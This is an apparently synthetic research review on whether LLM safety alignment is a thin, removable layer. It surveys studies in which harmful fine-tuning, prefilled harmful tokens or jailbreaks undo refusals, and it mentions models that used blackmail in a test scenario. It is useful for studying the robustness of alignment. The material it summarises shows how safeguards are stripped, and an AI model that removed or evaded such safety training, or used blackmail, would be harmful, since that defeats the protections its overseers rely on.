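These are strong results for a prompt, but answers earn higher grades for being clear, engaging and friendly, which the examples demonstrate directly. With three examples, Llama 2 7B scored 4.29 on safety, while the chat model scored a perfect 5.00. Eight examples raised this to 4.97 but lowered the other grades. With or without URIAL, the open models remained well behind OpenAI's models on mathematics and programming. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues expected that mathematics, programming and interactive agents might still require training.

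Critics pressed this point. According to Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Raghavendra and colleagues (2024) and Lambert (2025) argued that if a base model already had the abilities, a little training should bring it to its best performance. On many tasks, it takes a great deal. Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that the two sides had no shared definition of "superficial", and they offer one. The complexity of a task T at performance δ, given a model with weights θ, is

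C(T_δ | θ) = the length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on T when it can use θ

The program may contain a prompt, the weights of a small adapter, or compressed training examples with the code to train on them. URIAL, low-rank adapters and *LIMA* can therefore all be compared by program length in bits. The hypothesis is then that many tasks that would need a very long program without a pretrained model need only a short one with it.

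Nobody can compute the length of the shortest program, but any program that reaches the score sets an upper limit on it. Vergara-Browne and colleagues looked for short programs for mathematics, translation and instruction following, using models of 3 to 32 billion weights. Some programs of 151 kilobytes performed strongly. A 7-billion-weight model in 16-bit format takes up 14 gigabytes, about 90,000 times as much.

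But reaching a base model's best performance took programs of megabytes to gigabytes, while post-trained models reached the same performance with programs several orders of magnitude shorter. The hypothesis therefore holds in a narrower form. As its supporters found, a little information can greatly improve a base model on some tasks, but critics also found that the remaining gains can require far more information than a prompt could hold. The three tasks don't include refusing harmful requests, so the result doesn't show how much information safety training adds.

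A short program can also make a large change to the model, because the measure counts what the program stores but not the computation it runs. For example, a program that stores 151 kilobytes of training examples can alter all seven billion weights.

### Alignment that further training undoes

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, call a model's tendency to return to its pretrained behavior "elasticity." A model is elastic if a dataset much smaller than the one used to align it can bring it back close to that behavior. They distinguish resistance, a pretrained model's tendency to keep its original behavior, from rebound, in which a more thoroughly aligned model returns faster when training reverses direction. In their experiments, further training weakened the effects of alignment quickly at first, then more slowly as the model approached its pretrained behavior.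 This pattern was stronger in larger models and in models with more pretraining data.

Their explanation treats training as compression, since a model that predicts a text well can also store it in fewer bits. Let D₁ be the pretraining data, D₂ the much smaller alignment data, and D₃ a still smaller set of new data. Their theorem concerns a model that compresses all three together. As D₃ grows, compression of the alignment data worsens faster than compression of the pretraining data, by a factor of about

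k = |D₁| / |D₂|

If the pretraining data is 10,000 times larger, alignment should degrade about 10,000 times as fast, up to a constant. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs connected end to end, where the same pull stretches the weak spring much further than the stiff one.

The theorem is weaker support than the experiments. It ignores the order of training, but real developers train on the datasets one after another, and the last one has an outsized influence. Joint compression alone also doesn't imply the law. If the datasets had no text in common, mixing in D₃ would lower the probability of every older text by the same factor, whether the text came from a large dataset or a small one. The factor k must therefore come from the paper's further assumptions, which include a particular distribution of probabilities within each dataset.

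Other experiments do show alignment eroding under training that isn't aimed at it, such as the Samsung team's training on news and Lu and colleagues' training on arithmetic. But later training can also erode what a model learned before post-training. In the Nemotron experiment, post-training undid most of the effect of earlier training on constitution documents. To show that alignment is unusually fragile, one would have to test whether further training removes it faster than another behavior that the model learned just as recently and from as much data.

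Qi and colleagues link this fragility to the first few tokens. When they trained Llama 2 7B Chat on harmful examples, its predictions changed most at the start of the answer, and its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 87.9% within six training steps. They then tested whether protecting those positions would protect the whole behavior. Their modified training multiplies the usual gradient for the token at position t by

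w_t = 2σ(β_t Δ_t), where Δ_t = log π_aligned − log π_new

Here σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, π_aligned and π_new are the probabilities that the original and new models give the token, and β_t sets the strength of the protection. At the start of training, the two probabilities are equal and the weight is 1. If training makes a token ten times as likely, the weight falls to 0.02 when β_t is 2, but only to 0.89 when β_t is 0.1. Qi and colleagues protected the first five tokens more strongly, setting β_t to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four, and 0.1 after that.

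With this change, training on harmful examples raised the rate of harmful answers only to 4.6%, against 88.9% with ordinary training. After harmless training on summarizing conversations, the ordinary model gave harmful answers 23.4% of the time and the protected one 3.2%, with nearly equal summary scores (51.7 and 50.1). The performance gap was larger on GSM8K, where the protected model's accuracy was 37.4% and the ordinary model's was 41.7%. The protection works only if whoever runs the training chooses to use it, as a company that offers fine-tuning as a service might.

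Teaching the model to refuse in the middle of an answer helped less against further training. The resulting model lost less safety than the original when trained on harmless data. Training on harmful data could still undo its refusals, though in several cases less completely. Although its alignment extended well past the opening tokens, it was still fairly easy to reverse.

### A wrapper around an old ability

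Easy reversal would make sense if post-training left the old abilities intact and only changed when the model uses them. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, tested this in small transformers whose abilities they knew exactly. They pretrained one to count letters in a string, mostly the letter a, and fine-tuned it to count the letter b. In some of the fine-tuning data, every string had exactly one more b than a. The model could then solve the new task with

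count of b = (count of a) + 1

The fine-tuned model reuses its old ability to count a's and adds a small correction at the end, which Jain and colleagues call a wrapper. Removing 5 to 15 neurons from the model restored its ability to count a's and damaged its ability to count b's. A simple classifier could also still recover the number of a's from the model's activations.

They found the same in models that write simple children's stories. They fine-tuned such models to avoid plot twists, using three methods at two learning rates, then measured how fast each of the six versions relearned to write them. After 30 steps of retraining, 44% to 88% of the stories had a twist, depending on the version, against 31% for a model that had never seen twists in pretraining, so the fine-tuned models had kept much of what they needed to write twists.

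The conditions favored a wrapper, however. The letter-counting data had a built-in shortcut, and the learning rates were a tenth or a hundredth of the pretraining rate. With the higher of these rates and no shortcut in the data, fine-tuning did change how the model processed the strings. The models were also tiny and learned one new task at a time, while a full post-training run teaches many.

### Knowledge, truthfulness and refusal inside the model

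Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, studied the internals of ordinary language models, mainly Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. They compared each base model with its official instruct version and with a model whose only post-training was supervised fine-tuning.

To find where a model stores a fact, researchers gave it a true statement, such as that Paris is in France, and a false one, such as that Seattle is in France. They then copied activations from the true statement's run into the false statement's run, one layer and token at a time. If the model's answer moved from "false" toward "true", that layer and token carried the relevant knowledge. The maps of these locations were nearly identical before and after post-training, with correlations of 0.98 or more in Llama.

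Copying activations from the base model into the post-trained one worked almost every time, but copying them in the opposite direction often failed. Post-training had therefore kept the old representations usable and added new ones that the base model couldn't use. A wrapper would explain why copying from the base model worked, but the failures in the opposite direction suggest that post-training did more than add a wrapper.

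Du and colleagues also computed a direction in each model's activation space that separates true statements from false ones. The base model's direction classified statements in the instruct model about as well as the instruct model's own direction did, with differences of less than four points on each of six datasets. Adding the base model's direction to the instruct model's activations also changed its answers about as effectively as adding the instruct model's own.

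For refusal, by contrast, the base model's direction had a very low cosine similarity with the directions of both post-trained models. When Du and colleagues added a refusal direction to Llama 3.1 Instruct's activations, the model refused 100% of harmless requests with its own direction, 98% with the supervised model's, and 8% with the base model's. Another developer had trained the supervised model separately from the same base. Post-training thus changed how the model represents refusal, and two different recipes changed it in compatible ways. The size of the change depends on the recipe, however, since the base direction made the supervised model refuse 85% of harmless requests.

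Refusal is therefore shallow in one sense and deep in another. Training to refuse mainly changed the opening of the answer in Llama 2, while in Llama 3.1 it changed the internal direction that produces refusals. These findings are compatible because a model can compute something new in its middle layers and use it only to choose the first few words, after which ordinary language prediction continues the refusal. But the findings come from different generations of Llama, so testing both properties on one model would give better evidence.

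Post-training also changes a model's confidence, meaning how much probability it gives its chosen tokens. Certain neurons in the last layer raise or lower confidence without changing which token ranks highest. Largely the same neurons did this before and after post-training, and their properties were similar, so they don't explain the change. Du and colleagues did not identify its cause.

### Forgetting and reasoning gains

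If post-training were only a wrapper, models should keep what they learned in pretraining. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, tested this on nearly 30 pairs of models and about 100 groups of questions. They counted forgetting question by question, because an average can hide it. For example, a model that answers 80 of 100 questions correctly before a training stage and 70 after may have lost 20 correct answers and gained 10.

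Some of those changes are lucky guesses that came and went. Harmon and colleagues estimate their share from the accuracies before and after (a and b) and the number of answer options k:

forgetting expected from chance = (1 − a)(1 − b) / (k − 1)

With four options, this is 0.2 × 0.3 / 3, or 2%, so the example's adjusted forgetting is 18% rather than 20%. They call anything from 10% to 20% moderate.

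Instruction tuning of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 caused low to moderate forgetting, which was highest on questions about culture and general knowledge. Larger models forgot less. Training base models on long reasoning, through supervised examples or reinforcement learning, caused similar forgetting, which was also high on culture, but improved mathematics and logic much more. Some narrowly trained models forgot more. Several models trained on programming did badly partly because they answered ordinary questions in code, or gave a number when the answer should have been a letter.

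Such cases show why a wrong answer doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone. As Harmon and colleagues point out, the model may still have it but fail to give it in the expected form. The same doubt applies to the gains, many of which may come from a base model learning to use what it already knew. Post-training can therefore leave a model's stored knowledge where it was and still cause forgetting in its answers, so both findings can be right.

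If post-training adds new abilities, reasoning training is the most likely place to see it. To separate new abilities from better use of old ones, Harmon and colleagues also looked at models that had been instruction-tuned before reasoning training. With small datasets, these models forgot little and gained little, except on mathematics problems that require a written-out answer, where they gained a lot. With large datasets the results varied, and no single factor explained them. Intellect-2, the only model in that group trained with reinforcement learning, forgot and gained very little. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether long reinforcement learning builds new abilities or draws out old ones. Answering that would take a controlled run with checkpoints saved along the way.

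## Whether successful transfer shows that alignment is a thin, separate layer

Several research groups that showed post-training can transfer between models also make claims about what post-training is. Cao and colleagues conclude that whole post-training processes "can be effectively substituted with direct parameter delta integration", and they suppose that different kinds of training store information in "mutually orthogonal subspaces" of the weights. *Logit Grafting* has the subtitle "The Post-Training Delta is Sparse, Portable, and Powerful". Chawla, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) make the strongest claim in *ALIGNBEAM*, where they write that safety alignment "is not an intrinsic property of a model's weights", because a second model can supply it while the first generates text.

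Other researchers draw more cautious conclusions. In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) moved much of a small model's alignment to a larger one but still concluded that alignment "is not entirely superficial". Huang and colleagues leave open whether a chat vector can fully replace reinforcement learning from human feedback. Nutter and colleagues describe what their models learned from synthetic documents as "largely orthogonal to what post-training changes", but add that this may be specific to training on documents.

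To get from successful transfer to a thin, separate layer, one needs three premises:

1. Adding a delta gives the target the aligned behavior.
2. A change that works when added to another model doesn't depend on that model's details.
3. A change that doesn't depend on a model's details is separate and shallow.

The evidence supports premise 1 in part. Premises 2 and 3 fail as general rules.

### Safety tests of models with transferred post-training

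The best-known transfers show little about safety. Lin's and Cao's teams scored their main comparisons on knowledge, mathematics, programming and instruction following, and none of those tests checks whether a model refuses dangerous requests.

Huang and colleagues did test safety, giving their Chinese models 200 prompts in each of seven categories and having GPT-3.5 judge whether each answer was safe. The table gives the percentage of unsafe answers for two versions of LLaMA 2 13B with further pretraining in Chinese. The last column averages the seven categories.

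| Model and what followed the Chinese pretraining | Insults | Unfairness | Crime | Physical harm | Mental health | Privacy | Ethics | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional Chinese LLaMA: fine-tuning | 66.0 | 24.0 | 37.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 15.5 | 4.0 | 21.4 |
| Traditional Chinese LLaMA: full vector | 13.5 | 3.0 | 8.0 | 5.5 | 1.5 | 6.5 | 5.0 | 6.1 |
| Traditional Chinese LLaMA: fine-tuning and full vector | 7.5 | 4.0 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 6.0 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
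| Chinese-LLaMA: fine-tuning | 5.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.7 |
| Chinese-LLaMA: full vector | 2.5 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Chinese-LLaMA: half vector | 47.5 | 28.5 | 17.0 | 1.0 | 6.0 | 4.5 | 9.0 | 16.2 |
| Chinese-LLaMA: fine-tuning and half vector | 1.5 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.4 |

The clearest comparison is between the Traditional Chinese model with fine-tuning alone and the same model with the vector added. Both answered nearly every safety prompt in Chinese, and adding the vector cut unsafe answers from 21.4% to 3.4%. Most of the improvement came in insults, crime and unfairness. In physical harm, mental health and ethics, fine-tuning alone did slightly better than the vector alone, but with 200 prompts, a rate near 5% has a margin of error of about three points.

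The half-strength vector did badly on safety when applied to Chinese-LLaMA without fine-tuning. Cao and colleagues found that capability scores hardly changed between half and full strength, so safety may be more sensitive to the vector's strength than capability is. But the full vector made this model answer most safety prompts in English, and halving it brought the answers back to Chinese. We can't tell whether the model became less safe because the vector was weaker or because the model was answering in Chinese.

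Huang's team gives no unsafe rate for the continued models without fine-tuning or a vector, so we can't calculate how much of the gap the vector recovered. The team also had no human graders and no model trained with the same reinforcement learning in Chinese. It tested only ordinary risky requests, from seven categories of a benchmark, and left out the benchmark's attacks that try to trick the model.

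Two other groups transferred safety through outputs. Chen and colleagues stored the effect of LLaMA 2 7B Chat's post-training in a single linear map M, which predicts the logit delta from the base model's own logits:

s_P − s_B ≈ M · top_k(s_B)

Here top_k keeps the k highest logits and sets the rest to zero. Chen's team trained M to reproduce the chat model's probabilities and then attached it to the 13B base model. On AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, the share of harmful answers fell from 80% to zero. The map also made a 7B chat model safer after further fine-tuning had made it unsafe, cutting its harmful answers from 96% to 8% and lowering its MMLU score by one point. But the team had trained M partly on 421 questions from AdvBench, so the tests closely resembled the training data.

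Chawla and colleagues used a smaller model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, to protect models with 7 to 8 billion weights. For the first few tokens of an answer, their method averages the two models' probabilities, after converting the small model's most likely tokens to text and then to the larger model's tokens. It creates three candidate openings this way. The larger model then finishes each answer alone, and a third model picks the safest. The method doesn't subtract the output of the small model's base version, so it doesn't use a post-training delta. The table gives the average share of requests that the five larger models refused.

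| Harmful requests | Model alone | With the small model's help |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 38.1% | 91.5% |
| HarmBench, standard | 25.9% | 76.4% |
| HarmBench, with added context | 19.1% | 72.3% |
| Sorry-Bench | 27.3% | 59.7% |
| WildJailbreak (longer attacks) | 19.5% | 21.0% |

The method hardly helped against the longer attacks, and one finance model's refusal rate on them fell by 9.5 points. It also made models refuse more harmless requests, with Llama 3.1 8B's refusal rate rising from 5.6% to 40.0% on one test. Part of the gain in refusing harmful requests didn't come from the small model's alignment. When Chawla's team replaced the small model with its unaligned base version, Llama still refused 25% to 52% of harmful requests, depending on the test.

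They also tried starting every answer with a fixed opening. With this, Llama 3.1 8B refused 97.7% of AdvBench prompts, compared with 94.4% for their method, and the two approaches led it to refuse about as many harmless requests. DeepSeek-Math, another of the five models, began with a refusal and then gave the harmful answer until they extended the mixing from six tokens to twenty. Much of what the small model supplied was therefore an opening, as expected from the finding by Qi and colleagues that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens.

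Only Nutter and colleagues seem to have tested a model with a transferred weight delta under pressure. Their 120-billion-weight graft is equivalent to a base model trained on the constitution documents with the control's post-training delta added. It almost never used blackmail, and it averaged 98 on three other alignment tests, against 93 for the control. But the control had the same post-training delta and still used blackmail often, so the safety came from the documents. The experiment therefore shows that a transferred delta can leave a base model's good training intact, but not that safety learned in post-training transfers with the delta.

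These are very few tests for such a broad claim. Nobody seems to have published a test of whether a model that got its safety from a chat delta added to a different base resists jailbreaks, or of how well that safety survives further training. The results support the first premise for ordinary harmful requests. For deliberate attacks, the one direct comparison counts against the premise, but that comparison doesn't use a delta.

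### A patch that fits two editions of a program

Suppose a developer rewrites parts of 400 files in a 1,000-file program and saves the changes as a patch, which lists each edit and where it goes. The next edition of the program differs from the old one in just 10 files. If those 10 are random, the patch also changes about four of them, and its edits to the other 396 or so files still fit. The patch fits because the two editions share almost all their code, and it would fit equally well whether it changed the color of every menu or rebuilt the way the program stores data. But a patch that changes one line will fail on another company's program that doesn't have that line.

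Whether a weight delta transfers depends mainly on how similar the two models are, and only a little on how deep the changes go, much as with a software patch. Almost all successful transfers so far were to close relatives of the source model, either the same developer's next release or the same base model after further pretraining.

Adding a weight delta is also riskier than applying a patch. A patching tool compares the lines around each edit with those recorded in the patch and stops if they differ, but addition always produces a model, even if the weight positions don't correspond. A patch can also apply cleanly and still break the program if an edited function relies on another that changed in the new version. The interaction term δᵀHτ measures this kind of conflict between two changes to the weights.

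Lin and colleagues hypothesized that fine-tuning two versions of a model on the same data produces about the same delta, which is close to the second premise. Their experiments with OLMo 2 checkpoints show that this does not hold in general, since deltas learned on early pretraining checkpoints badly damaged the later models. Rinaldi and colleagues found that adapting a delta to its target works better than plain addition, which suggests that the target's details matter.

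Cao and colleagues limit their claim to what they call homologous models, which have the same number of layers, heads and dimensions and the same tokenizer. Two models pretrained separately from different random weights can meet this definition, and in the CLIP experiments plain addition between such models did more harm than good. The definition does not require shared lineage, which success seems to depend on.

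Successful transfer to a closely related model is only weak evidence that alignment is a thin layer. Suppose, using invented figures, that such a transfer would succeed 95% of the time if post-training were a thin layer and 90% of the time if it were a deep change. If we thought the two equally likely beforehand, a success would raise the chance of a thin layer only to 51%. If the target were a distant model and the rates were 80% for a thin layer and 10% for a deep change, a success would raise the chance to 89%. Transfers between distant models are therefore far more informative, but with weight deltas they usually fail.

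A failure isn't proof of depth either, because reordering a network's units is enough to stop even a shallow delta from fitting.

### Why a portable change can still go deep

The transferred model T + τ has the same weights as P + δ, the old assistant plus the change from further pretraining, so whatever a successful transfer proves about τ, it also proves about δ. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, δ came from training on Traditional Chinese, and adding it to LLaMA 2 Chat produced an assistant that works in Chinese. By the reasoning of the third premise, learning Chinese would then also be a thin, separate layer, as would everything Meta changed between the base models of Llama 3.0 and 3.1. Few people would accept that conclusion, and more plausibly both changes reach far into the network and happen to interfere little with each other.

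The weights don't show a separate layer either. Post-training deltas cover nearly every weight matrix, usually at close to full rank, and the sparsity of reinforcement-learning updates comes largely from rounding. Cao and colleagues found that feed-forward layers consistently change more than attention layers in both the Llama and Qwen families, but feed-forward layers exist throughout the network, so this doesn't put post-training in one place.

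If deltas were separate modules, one could presumably stack them. Cao's team added half of Llama 3.1's own post-training delta and half of the medical delta to the Llama 3.1 base model, and compared the result with the same base plus the full medical delta.

| Test | Full medical delta | Half of each delta | Llama 3.0 Instruct, for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 75.4 | 82.3 | 66.2 |
| MATH | 24.4 | 40.8 | 27.6 |
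| Clinical knowledge | 89.4 | 85.7 | 75.1 |
| Anatomy | 84.4 | 75.6 | 74.8 |

The combination gained general ability but lost medical knowledge, and in anatomy it did hardly better than an ordinary assistant. Cao and colleagues expected the loss because they had added only half of the medical delta. If the deltas were separate modules, there would be no reason to halve either one. Adding both at full strength would better test whether they are separate, but Cao and colleagues don't report that result.

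A logit delta transfers without being located anywhere in the target's weights. Although it is easy to add, it comes from two complete small networks, so it can depend on the text in as complicated a way as those networks allow.

Chawla and colleagues' claim that safety isn't a property of the weights has a similar weakness. In their comparison, adding LlamaGuard, a separate model that screens requests, brought refusals on AdvBench to 99.4% without changing the protected model. This shows that adding a second model can make a system safe, but it doesn't show where the safety of an ordinary post-trained model comes from, or that it could be removed as easily as a filter.

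### What transfer between families does show

Defenders of the thin-layer view have a good reply, which is that similarity between two sets of weights can't explain why a logit delta from one family of models works in another. Zhang and colleagues got a Llama model to reason at length using a logit delta from a small pair of Qwen models. The Llama and Qwen base models had different developers, training data and random starting weights. The fact that some changes can be added together also needs explaining, since two long training runs could have interfered badly with each other and often didn't.

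The most likely explanation for the first fact is that different base models make similar predictions, so a correction such as "answer the question instead of asking another" has a similar effect on both. This explanation requires post-training's effect to be simply related to the base model's outputs, at least on ordinary requests. Chen and colleagues give more direct evidence for such a relation. They froze every layer of the LLaMA 2 base models except the last, which turns the network's internal state into logits, and trained that layer to imitate the chat models. The table gives the results.

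| Model | Harmful answers on AdvBench | GSM8K | TruthfulQA (true and informative answers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B base | 66% | 3.7% | 34% |
| 7B base, last layer changed | 0% | 14.0% | 66% |
| 7B Chat | 0% | 23.0% | 68% |
| 13B base | 80% | 6.6% | 23% |
| 13B base, last layer changed | 0% | 22.6% | 55% |
| 13B Chat | 0% | 32.4% | 71% |

Changing the last layer was enough for the harmful requests, and it recovered over half of the gain in arithmetic. The adjusted model's predictions nearly matched the chat model's over the first ten or so tokens, but matched less closely later in the answer. In one example from Chen's team, the adjusted model set out the right steps for a shopping problem but added 204, 160 and 330 to get 894, while the chat model got the correct 694. The team concludes that post-training also improves reasoning and the use of context, which a change to the last layer can't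 do.

This is better evidence for a thin layer than any transfer, because it limits where the change can be. But the change isn't necessarily small, since the last layer of the 7B model has 131 million weights. It also shows only that changing the last layer can produce refusals, while Du and colleagues found that ordinary post-training had altered how Llama 3.1 represents refusal internally. Many different changes can produce the same refusals, and ordinary post-training doesn't necessarily make the shallowest one.

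Successful transfer therefore supports a weaker claim than the thin-layer view. In closely related models, post-training and other changes to the base model interact little in the behaviors researchers have measured. On ordinary requests, much of post-training's effect is to shift probability among continuations that were already plausible under the base model, which is why the effect can carry over to a model that makes similar predictions. Neither finding shows that alignment sits in a separate place in the weights, that it is easy to remove, or that it will hold under attack.

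### Experiments that would separate the readings

The most useful experiment would vary the distance between the source and the target while keeping everything else fixed. One could continue the pretraining of an open model such as OLMo 2 7B on ordinary text until its weights had moved by, say, 10% of their length. Because continued pretraining seems to preserve linear connectivity, mixtures of the old and new base models would then provide targets at every smaller distance without further training. For each target T, the experiment needs three models:

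- T without post-training
- T plus the old delta
- T after its own post-training with the same recipe as the source

The scores should then cover safety under pressure as well as plain harmful requests. Useful tests include jailbreaks, answers that already begin with five or forty harmful tokens, scenarios like the blackmail test, and refusals of harmful requests after further training on harmless data. The tests should also measure how often the model refuses harmless requests, because a model that refuses everything would otherwise look perfectly safe.

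A second delta would serve as a control. It should come from training that nobody considers shallow, such as pretraining on a new language, and researchers should add it to assistants at the same range of distances. Without this control, a successful transfer of the post-training delta can't count as a sign of shallowness, because deep changes might transfer equally far. The two readings make different predictions:

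| Measurement | If post-training is a thin, separate layer | If it is a deep change that close relatives can share |
|---|---|---|
| Safety with the old delta, as the target moves away | Stays close to that of the target's own post-training | Falls with distance, perhaps sooner under attack |
| Range of the control delta | Shorter than that of the post-training delta | About the same |
| Effect of deleting one group of layers from the delta | Safety depends on a few layers and survives the loss of the rest | Safety weakens gradually, whichever layers go |

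Distance alone might also reduce the effect of a thin layer if the layer's inputs changed, so the first row is weak evidence without the second. The third row also needs careful interpretation, because a model can have several ways of refusing that compensate for one another.

Another experiment would take much less compute because it needs no training. It would steer the Llama 2 70B base model with the logit delta of the 7B chat model, as Liu, Han and colleagues did, but start the model's answers with harmful text. If the steered model then gives harmful answers about as often as the 7B chat model did in Qi and colleagues' tests, the transfer has copied the weakness along with the refusals. Clearly fewer harmful answers would mean that the larger model contributes some resistance of its own, and clearly more would mean that even the 7B model's limited protection depends on more than its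 logit delta carries.
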